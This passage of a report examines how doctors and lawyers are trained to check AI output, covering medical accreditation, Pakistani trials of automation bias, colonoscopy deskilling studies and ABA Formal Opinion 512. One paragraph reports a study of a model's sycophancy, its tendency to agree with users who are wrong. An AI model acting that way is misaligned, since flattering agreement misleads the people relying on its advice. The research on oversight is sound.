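| Collaborative care | Analyse how AI tools change teams, roles and workflows | Partial: could settle who checks and who may override |
| Critical appraisal | Evaluate the quality, accuracy, safety and biases of tools and their data | Direct: knowing a system's limits |
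| Continuous improvement | Keep learning, and stay vigilant as skills decline | Direct: automation bias and deskilling |
| Ethics | Explain how social, economic and political systems influence AI tools | Little |

Even the two areas that directly concern oversight leave a good deal out. Evaluating a tool and the data behind it is largely a job for the hospital committee that buys it, but a doctor has to judge whether a particular output is right for a particular patient. A tool with an excellent record can still be wrong about that patient. The fifth area names "automation complacency", meaning too little attention to automated output because it seems reliable, but the outline doesn't cover the opposite error of overriding a correct output.

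### What the research behind these lists amounts to

*What the AI era doctor should know* (2026), a scoping review in *npj Digital Medicine*, collects AI competencies proposed for medical students up to July 2025. The reviewers searched four databases, in all languages, and found 54 studies from 22 countries. They condensed 564 statements from these studies into 37 competencies and 170 learning objectives.

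The competencies fall into seven domains: theory, clinical applications, critical appraisal of AI output, ethics, law and regulation, professionalism, and research. Critical appraisal is the domain closest to everyday oversight. The studies agreed most on critical appraisal, ethical and legal oversight, and a basic understanding of how AI works.

The agreement among the 54 sources means less than it seems to, because most were editorials or opinion pieces whose writers may well have read one another. The sources mostly described curricula in theory, without fully implementing or evaluating them. The review is therefore a good guide to what medical educators think students should learn, but weak evidence that learning it helps.

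It also gives a sense of how much freedom the LCME has left schools. A school must name at most three objectives, and the literature contains 170. Two schools could comply without sharing any objectives, and one of them might not teach students to check AI output.

### Residency, licensing and continuing education

About a quarter of the doctors practising in the United States went to medical schools abroad, which the LCME does not accredit. But nearly all of them complete an American residency, so residencies could teach doctors whom the new rule does not cover.

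The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits residencies, groups its expectations under six competencies: patient care, medical knowledge, practice-based learning and improvement, communication, professionalism, and systems-based practice. The LCME's new Standard 7 uses almost the same headings. The overlap should make it easier for residencies to build on what students learned about AI, but a programme could cover headings this broad without teaching any specific oversight skill.

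What residents learn about AI seems to depend heavily on where they train. *US Medical Residencies Are Flying Blind on AI Training, National Survey* (2026) reports that internal medicine residency directors described formal teaching as inconsistent, while their residents were already using generative AI informally. The AMA's *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?* describes programmes looking for ways to fit AI into the curriculum.

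Informal use of AI without teaching is a likely cause of never-skilling, in which residents never develop a skill, and a supervisor who sees only a well-written note may not notice. A programme could reduce the risk with little effort by having residents commit to a diagnosis before consulting AI, at least some of the time.

The licensing examination tests unaided skill in three parts, called Steps. Students normally take Steps 1 and 2 during medical school, and doctors usually take Step 3 during residency. Step 3 includes simulated cases in which candidates order tests and treatments and see how the patient responds. These cases would be a natural place to add AI recommendations, some right and some wrong, and record what candidates do with them.

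Adding AI to the examination would influence schools quickly, because the LCME already collects graphs of each school's results by subject on Steps 1 and 2. A visiting team could see from those graphs that students are poor at overseeing AI only if the examiners tested that skill and reported the results separately.

Doctors choose most of their continuing education subjects, but some are compulsory. Since June 2023, federal law has required doctors who prescribe controlled drugs to complete a one-time total of eight hours of training on treating addiction. Lawmakers could require training on AI in the same way, though this would guarantee only that doctors attend.

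The AMA adopted a policy on AI literacy in late 2025, and its chief executive, John Whyte, spoke of "an urgent need for a standardized educational framework". The AMA cannot impose one, but it plans to press for money to train teachers. That may help more than another framework, because many teachers never studied AI.

### The British arrangement

In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council (GMC) has most of the powers that several institutions share in the United States. It sets the outcomes that graduates must reach, checks the medical schools, registers doctors, and decides every five years whether each doctor may keep a licence to practise. Its *Outcomes for graduates* dates from 2018, before large language models came into clinical use. Its general professional standards require doctors to work within the limits of their competence, including when they use AI tools.

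Since 2024–25, students graduating from British medical schools have also had to pass the Medical Licensing Assessment, which consists of a knowledge test common to all schools and a clinical examination that each school runs to the GMC's requirements. The Medical Schools Council, which represents the schools, helps them deliver the knowledge test but cannot dictate their curricula.

The GMC could therefore write AI oversight into the outcomes, have schools test it in the clinical examination, and ask about it in the appraisals on which a doctor's continued licence depends. No American body can do all three alone. But a single regulator can also hold back every school in the country by moving slowly, or impose the same bad idea on all of them. The American system at least allows some schools to move early.

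### How much to leave to the schools

The best argument for giving schools discretion is that the literature is mostly opinion, so a detailed national syllabus would be a guess, and schools would be stuck with it for years. AI tools will change several times between the start of a medical degree and the end of a residency. Teaching hospitals use different products, and a syllabus tied to one of them would be useless elsewhere. A compulsory course could also do harm if it taught students to distrust AI indiscriminately.

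Experts also disagree about emphasis. Whyte wants medical students to learn how AI tools function and where their limits lie, just as they learn anatomy. AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* (2026) reports on a session at the association's November meeting where two educators and an AI expert urged schools to change their teaching quickly and concentrate on the skills unique to human physicians. A crowded curriculum may not have room for both approaches, so it would be sensible to let schools try different ones and compare the results.

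But schools have had this freedom all along, and in the preliminary figures only a third of them reported any required teaching. Experiments are also useful only if someone measures the results, and the LCME does not require schools to measure error detection or false overrides. In 2030 it may therefore have well over a hundred different courses and no way to tell which ones worked. Two randomised trials of AI training for doctors in Pakistan have shown that such evidence can be collected. Patients, meanwhile, cannot choose their doctor by how seriously the doctor's medical school took the subject.

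The LCME could set binding requirements without writing a national syllabus. It could require every school to show that its students can diagnose without AI, catch errors in AI outputs and leave correct outputs alone, while letting each school choose the tools, cases and teaching. Specialties could then add their own detail, as endoscopists have begun to do for software that detects polyps. The requirements would still apply after a school changed products, because students would need the same three skills.

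Failing individual students on such a test would be premature because a reliable score requires many cases, but this concern doesn't apply to results for a whole class. The LCME issues a version of its data form for each year's visits, so it could ask for those results, and add a question about AI to the student survey, without revising Element 7.2.

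## Doctors trained in AI literacy: two trials in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), and colleagues have tested how doctors use a large language model after taking a course on its strengths and weaknesses. In their first trial, doctors who could consult the model scored far higher than doctors who could not. In their second, they planted errors in the model's advice, and the doctors' scores fell. Every doctor in both trials had taken the course, so neither shows whether it helped.

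### With and without GPT-4o

The first trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Sixty licensed doctors from several medical institutions took part, and 58 finished. In the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (2025), Akhtar and colleagues planned at least 10 hours of training on using the model, writing prompts and evaluating the output. According to LUMS, the doctors received 20 hours, which covered how to recognise the AI's errors.

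The researchers then randomly assigned the doctors to two groups. One could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, as well as the usual resources. The other could use PubMed (a database of medical research), Google without its AI summaries, or any other resource except a language model, according to Veeva's *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*, a copy of the trial's entry in a public registry. Both groups had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes (short written descriptions of a patient).

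Experts graded each answer on the diagnoses the doctor considered, the findings for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, and those without it scored 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

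### Errors in half the cases

The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. This time the researchers supplied GPT-4o's recommendations for six vignettes, and the doctors could choose whether to consult them. Half the doctors got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases.

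| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the harm one wrong recommendation can do, because half the cases in the second group contained no errors. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, they lowered reasoning scores on those cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the rest, the drop among those who did was nearer 40 points (28 ÷ 0.7). Both estimates are rough, but they are a better guide to the effect of reading bad advice than the 14-point difference.

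The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice. That error rate is also much higher than any hospital would knowingly accept, and doctors who keep running into errors may become more careful. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns in a brief that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely errs. Individual errors could therefore do more harm in ordinary practice than they did in the trial.

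Having correct advice available was not enough to prevent mistakes in the error-free group, where nearly 10% of first-choice diagnoses were wrong. Some of these doctors presumably never opened the advice, so the figure is not the rate at which doctors wrongly overrode it.

### Has anyone tested the training itself?

LUMS concludes from the first trial that training in how to evaluate AI outputs is essential. That may be true, but the trial can't show it because everyone in it was trained. The second trial doesn't show that the training failed either, since untrained doctors might have done even worse.

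To find out, researchers would have to randomise which doctors take the course. They could train half the doctors, give everyone a mix of right and wrong advice, compare the groups, and then offer the course to the rest. Judging by the width of the confidence interval in the second trial, another trial with 44 doctors would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 8 points.

Trials of this kind seem to be rare, and the closest examples did not involve doctors. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Participants did this before and after training that was either general or focused on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. After the training, the assistant copied users' wrong rankings less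 often, but errors still spread through the conversations. Because both groups received training, this study also does not show how much better they did than untrained people.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared 141 people who role-played the training of a language model with a control group of 133 who did not. The role-players rated their own AI literacy higher (55.2 against 51.4), but a self-rating is weak evidence that someone will catch a wrong diagnosis.

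Courses for doctors often have only that kind of evidence. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a 30-minute workshop for American residents, confidence in appraising AI output rose from 60% to 80%. The surveys were anonymous, fewer residents answered the second one, and there was no control group.

### An American trial with a very different result

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, reported the trial described earlier, in which access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to American doctors' scores. The training in Pakistan may not explain why the first Pakistani trial had a different result.

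| | Goh and colleagues | First Pakistani trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 50 in the United States, including 24 residents | 58 in Pakistan |
| AI course before the trial | No | Yes |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score without the model | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Score with the model | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Model alone | 92% (median) | About 83% |

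The doctors who used a model did about equally well in both trials. Nearly all of the contrast comes from the doctors who didn't, who scored 74% in the other trial and 42.6% in Pakistan, so the Pakistani group had far more room to improve. Those two scores don't show how the countries' doctors compare, because different experts did the grading and the trials differed in many other ways. Even Qazi's two trials are hard to compare. Doctors with unaltered help from GPT-4o scored 71.4% in one and 84.9% in the other, perhaps partly because the second trial supplied the recommendations ready-made.

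Some of the model's lead could come from the scoring, which rewards complete written answers. Goh and colleagues asked for three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, and gave points for every part. The Pakistani researchers graded similar elements. A language model can fill in a form like this quickly and completely, while a doctor with ten minutes may leave out something obvious.

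The American data offer weak evidence that practice helps. Doctors who already used language models more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4, and the others gained nothing. But the interval for the regular users runs from −7 to 16, so their gain could easily be due to chance.

### Experience protects doctors only partly

Years of practice might protect doctors from bad advice even if a course doesn't reliably do so. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment that Sánchez reviews. They had 27 radiologists grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

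When the AI's suggestion was right, experience made little difference to accuracy. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for the least experienced, 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 45.5% for the most experienced. The most experienced were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to grade these mammograms correctly, but still got more than half of them wrong. Assessing radiologists only on cases where the AI was right would therefore show almost no difference by experience.

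Other studies had more mixed results. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, found that medical students and the least experienced doctors were the most likely to follow wrong advice, but also the most likely to stick to a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, found that wrong advice reduced accuracy by 7 percentage points. It found no significant difference between early-career and established doctors in how much the AI improved their accuracy.

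### When the model scores higher than the doctor

In the first Pakistani trial, the doctors would have scored higher by copying out GPT-4o's answers. Similar results have appeared in other trials and with newer models. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later randomised trials, one by Goh's group and one by Everett and colleagues. In both, AI improved doctors' performance, but the doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

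A weaker overseer can still improve on a stronger system if the two make different mistakes and the overseer can tell which of them is right. The best figures on whether doctors can do this come from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. They could then change their answers after seeing those from CORA, an AI system that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook.

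The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, a figure calculated from the researchers' counts. A doctor's judgement about the AI matters most when either the doctor's first answer or CORA's is right, but not both, as happened in 219 of the 736 decisions.

| In the 219 cases where only one was right | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| If doctors had always kept their own answer | 48 |
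| What the doctors actually did | 141 |
| If doctors had always accepted CORA's answer | 171 |
| If doctors had always known which was right | 219 |

The doctors did much better than they would have by ignoring CORA, but worse than they would have by always following it. They kept their own correct answer in a respectable 31 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong, but failed to adopt its correct answer in 61 of the other 171. As with the reviewer who overrides too many correct outputs, their larger loss came from rejecting correct advice. If they had also kept their own answer in the remaining 17 cases where CORA was wrong, they would have reached 158 correct answers, still short of the 171 they would have reached by always following it.

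The doctors are still useful, because the results in the bottom row of the table are well above those in the row before it. How much of that gap a doctor could close depends partly on whether doctors and models make mistakes on the same cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors questioned simulated patients, sometimes with a diagnostic assistant and sometimes without. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. The difference was not statistically significant, and one researcher works for the company that makes the assistant. Still, the 38.8% figure suggests that doctors and AI share many of their mistakes, which doctors are poorly placed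 to catch.

### What newer models change

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old. In April 2026 a team that included Goh tested 101 American doctors with GPT-5.4. The experiment is now part of *First, do NOHARM* (2025), by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues. The doctors wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Access to AI improved their plans, but doctors who used it still scored below many AI systems working alone.

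The transcripts help explain why. Doctors who used GPT-5.4 exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, and they often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. When the researchers added all of its recommendations to the doctors' plans, the combined plans beat both the doctors and GPT-5.4. So the doctors knew things that the model had missed, but they lost this advantage by leaving out too many of its recommendations.

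The models' lead over doctors depends on the task and the grading. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), as summarised by epocrates, compared a model with doctors on 76 emergency cases. At the first assessment, when there was least information, the model found the correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases and the doctors in 50.0% to 55.3%. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* describes a study in which every model failed more than 80% of the time at listing the possible diagnoses, but less than 40% of the time at naming the final one. The two findings can both be true, since a model can fail most of the time on a hard task and still do better than a doctor.

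### Skills that could make a doctor's review worthwhile

Doctors have the clearest advantage where they have information the model lacks. In the first Pakistani trial, doctors outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases, and Qazi says these involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seems to have missed. Vignettes probably understate this advantage, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and written down what matters. In a clinic, the doctor has to do that first, and if the model receives a poor description of the patient, it may give an answer that fits the description but not the patient's actual problem.

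Doctors also need to look for what the AI has left out. Wu and colleagues tested 24 AI systems and found that omissions made up more than 80% of the systems' potentially severe errors. A doctor who only checks the AI's recommendations will miss a test that it should have recommended but didn't. Committing to an answer before consulting the AI, as residents could do with a diagnosis, makes such gaps easier to see.

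Checking the evidence is hard. When CORA was wrong and the doctors thought none of its citations supported its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a citation did support it, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, but they suggest that a course could teach doctors to ask whether a passage establishes the answer or merely discusses the same disease. Trainers could pair right and wrong answers with good and bad citations and score the doctors' responses.

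Deferring to the model may be the least natural skill for a doctor. An expert who disagrees with a stronger system will usually be wrong, as the doctors in the CORA study were in 171 of 219 cases. A doctor who disagrees should therefore look for a specific reason to doubt the answer, such as a finding the model did not have or a source that does not support its claim. If the doctor finds none, accepting the answer will often be better, although a dangerous treatment may still justify a second opinion.

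Doctors may also need some help from the system's design. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The traffic light would be least useful where all the models are prone to the same error.

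## Colonoscopy: keeping a skill that software now assists

The trials of diagnostic advice tested doctors who could consult AI. In colonoscopy, researchers have also tested how well doctors who are used to AI work without it.

### What the software does

An endoscopist, the doctor who performs a colonoscopy, passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then withdraws it slowly while inspecting the lining on a screen. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer over several years. Polyp-detection software analyses the video as it arrives and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, sometimes with a sound. The doctor decides whether the box marks a real polyp and whether to remove it.

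The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each extra percentage point is associated with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer after the examination. The software seems to raise the rate. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it.

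The software analyses only what the camera shows, so it can't find a polyp behind a fold that the doctor hasn't opened up or in a stretch of bowel that the doctor passed too quickly. It also marks a lot of normal tissue. Half of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey in the American veterans' health system thought it gave too many false alerts, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. A doctor therefore needs unaided skill to reject false alerts, and even more to notice a polyp that the software has not marked.

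### A drop in detection at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced the software at the end of 2021. After that, the appointment date determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without it in about the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

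The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

If better detection does prevent cancer at the rate above, a six-point drop would mean about 20% more cancers after colonoscopy (1 ÷ 0.97⁶). That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). These are the adenomas most likely to become cancer, but they are too rare for a study of this size to be conclusive.

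### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of other changes at the same time, and there were many. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with the software on. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers could adjust for both, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

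Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may also have been tired or rushed. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, so they could not check this.

Some of the drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, saw its rate fall by 12.1 points. The combined rate at the other three fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, and the 95% confidence interval for that change just includes zero. This shows how much of the finding depends on one centre, although excluding the most extreme centre after seeing the results is not a fair test.

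The best reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the patients they examined with the software on, which is also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived. If doctors had only become worse at working alone, the software should have made up for much of the loss. Either the software did little at these centres or something else was lowering detection for everyone.

Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani asks whether someone with decades of experience could lose it in three months, or whether the doctors had just changed their habits. The difference matters to trainers because a doctor who has stopped searching carefully may need only a reminder, while one who can no longer recognise a flat polyp needs practice. Budzyń and colleagues later described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials.

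### The Norwegian trial

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also took part in a trial with a different design. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each of these three phases. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

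The data came from Norway's national endoscopy registry and covered 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The outcome was the share in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Doctors estimate a polyp's size by comparing it with an instrument, so the measure does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

| Detection rate | Before the software | With the software | Without it afterwards |
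|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Poland, experienced (adenomas of any size) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group differed significantly from its starting level, so Pedersen and colleagues found neither lasting learning nor deskilling.

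The trial does not rule out a fairly large loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise. The trial did not count polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors were missing. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice over roughly a year and a half, which could have hidden some deskilling. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

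The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using the software. That would help hospitals that abandon it, but most hospitals that buy the software intend to keep it, so the Polish study is closer to their situation. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did no better with the software, so they may have paid it too little attention to become dependent on it.

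A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in this respect. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one hospital for three years while half the examination rooms had the software. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. But an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the team included people who had developed the software. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore a reasonable worry, but the one study that supports it is badly confounded, and the two studies that found no deskilling could have missed it.

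### The European curriculum

In December 2025 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, a professional association, published a curriculum for endoscopists who use AI or are about to. Mori led this too, and has received fees from Olympus, which made the software in the Polish study. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, set out six statements in three phases:

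- Before adopting AI, doctors need basic competence in standard endoscopy and an understanding of AI concepts, and educational programmes should include practice with approved systems.
- During training, they should learn about the biases that affect people working with AI, and learn not to rely on it exclusively.
- Once they use it independently, someone should monitor indicators such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after the software's introduction.

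Unaided competence comes first on this list, but Mori and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend either giving trainees AI from the start or waiting until they have the basic skills. Their curriculum also does not require a set number of unaided procedures, a set number of teaching hours or an examination.

Monitoring is the only assessment, and it works better for a department than for a single doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the Polish one in one endoscopist, a hospital would need about 820 of that doctor's unaided colonoscopies from before the software arrived and another 820 from after. The 19 Polish doctors together did fewer than that. A department could pool its doctors' results, as a medical school could pool a class's, if the doctors keep doing some colonoscopies with the software off. The curriculum mentions that measuring doctors' own ability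 might require a period without AI, and that a hospital might remove the software if the results are bad.

The curriculum rests on expert opinion. The task force searched the literature and found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence in the usual way, so it drafted statements and put them to an anonymous vote. Each needed 80% agreement, and all six passed in the first round with 90% or more. The curriculum is not binding, and its disclaimer says it should not be treated as a legal standard of care.

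### Compared with a general AI course

The 20-hour course that Qazi's doctors took in Pakistan taught them about language models in general, and planted errors still misled them. The European curriculum's narrower scope gives it some advantages. It covers one kind of work, calls for practice on the actual product, and uses a performance measure that many hospitals already collect. It also covers algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a system after seeing it make a mistake.

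A general course can reach every medical student, including those who will never do a colonoscopy, and some of it will still apply when a hospital changes its software. But Mori and colleagues found no study, in endoscopy or elsewhere, of training people to interact better with AI.

The adenoma detection rate is also a one-sided test of oversight, because a doctor could score very well by removing everything the software marked, including a lot of harmless tissue. In one meta-analysis that Zhang and colleagues review, doctors with AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. In *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026) want hospitals to track false positives too, and trainees to practise on simulated cases where they disagree with the AI.

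### Trainees who have never worked without it

The three studies provide little evidence about never-skilling. The Polish doctors had been qualified for decades, the Japanese study left out novices, and even the inexperienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they began. A beginner who has the software from the first day would have no earlier skill to return to.

The software also raises trainees' detection rates while it is on. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes an editorial that warns the software could be a crutch, hiding a lack of skill until someone takes it away.

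The harm is also plausible because AI seems to change how doctors look at the screen. In a 2025 letter to the journal that published the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI. They worry that trainees will learn to look for the software's boxes instead of polyps. They propose regular sessions with the software off, similar to pilots' practice of flying by hand, and separate teaching on serrated lesions, which are precancerous growths that are harder to see.

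Lei and colleagues are less worried. They cite a cohort study in which doctors who trained with the software later had higher detection rates than those who trained without it. They also compare the software to displays of the tube's position inside the patient, which trainees learn to use and can manage without. The comparison is only partly helpful, because those displays don't show the doctor what to notice.

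Researchers could settle much of this with a trial that randomly assigns beginners to start with the software or to get it after, say, 200 colonoscopies, and then tests everyone without it. The same design would suit programmers who learn with a coding assistant.

### Which skills could doctors give up?

Perhaps some of this loss is acceptable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call it "skill reallocation" in their reply to the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). If software reliably spots polyps, doctors can spend less effort on that and more on exposing the whole lining and deciding what to do about any polyps found. People gave up mental arithmetic for calculators on similar grounds. Van de Sande and colleagues still want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately and to schedule practice with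 it off.

The argument depends on the software being available and reliable. Availability is the smaller problem. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, points to cyber-attacks and IT failures, which do happen. But unlike a pilot whose autopilot fails and who has to keep flying, a hospital can postpone most colonoscopies until the system is working again, although patients then have to repeat the bowel preparation.

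Polyp-detection software is less reliable than a calculator, which is right essentially every time. The extra lesions it finds are mostly very small adenomas, and its benefit for advanced adenomas and serrated lesions is smaller or inconsistent, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review. It also did not significantly improve detection in a trial of patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*.

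Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on the comparison used. Randomised trials compare doctors with the software on and off. If using it has made those doctors worse without it, the trials exaggerate the benefit, as Budzyń and colleagues point out. To find out what it has gained, a hospital needs to compare doctors using the software with the same doctors before they ever had it. In the Polish data, the software looks 2.9 points better on the trials' comparison (25.3% against 22.4%) but 3.1 points worse against the earlier baseline (25.3% against 28.4%), though the same confounding affects the second figure.

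A fall in bowel cancers would be stronger evidence for the software than a rise in the number of polyps found. In a large American study reported by the HMP Global Learning Network, 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. That is encouraging, but it is another before-and-after comparison, and no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths.

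Colonoscopy involves several skills, and the case for giving them up is stronger for some than for others. Doctors must stay good at handling the camera and exposing the lining, because the software depends on both. They also need to tell a polyp from a fold or a bubble, or they will remove whatever the software marks. The skill they could best give up is spotting very small polyps unaided, if the software proves better at it over several years. Even then, some endoscopists would have to keep the skill and work regularly with the software off, because otherwise a hospital would have no one who could tell when an update had made the software worse.

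## Law schools and the bar: what future lawyers must learn about AI

Nobody measures how well a lawyer researches or drafts, whereas a hospital can count the adenomas an endoscopist finds. Clients therefore have to trust the legal profession's formal requirements, which in the United States are a degree, an examination and a set of conduct rules. The conduct rules already oblige lawyers to check AI output, but neither the accreditation standards for the degree nor the examination requires them to learn how.

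### How Americans become lawyers

Most American lawyers earn a bachelor's degree in any subject and then a three-year law degree, the Juris Doctor. To practise in a state, they must usually also pass its bar examination, a shorter test on professional conduct and a character check. The state's highest court generally sets these requirements, and it can suspend or disbar lawyers who break its conduct rules.

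Unlike new doctors, new lawyers in most states may take on clients alone as soon as the court admits them to the bar. Many join firms where senior lawyers review their work, but others open their own offices and may have to learn on a client's case whatever law school didn't teach them about checking AI output.

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national association of lawyers, writes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct and, through a separate council, accredits law schools. The rules are binding only in states that adopt them, and nearly every state has done so with local changes. Salkin and Rosenblum (2026) explain in *The Threat to ABA Accreditation of Legal Education* that the ABA's policymaking bodies do not appoint the council's members or take part in decisions about individual schools, and that the council has the final say on its own standards. The ABA can therefore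 advise every lawyer to be competent with AI even though its council does not require law schools to teach the subject.

### Formal Opinion 512, duty by duty

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. The committee explained how six existing duties apply to lawyers who use tools such as large language models.

| Duty | Model Rules | What the lawyer should do |
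|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.1 | Understand what the specific tool does well and badly, and check its output as closely as the task requires |
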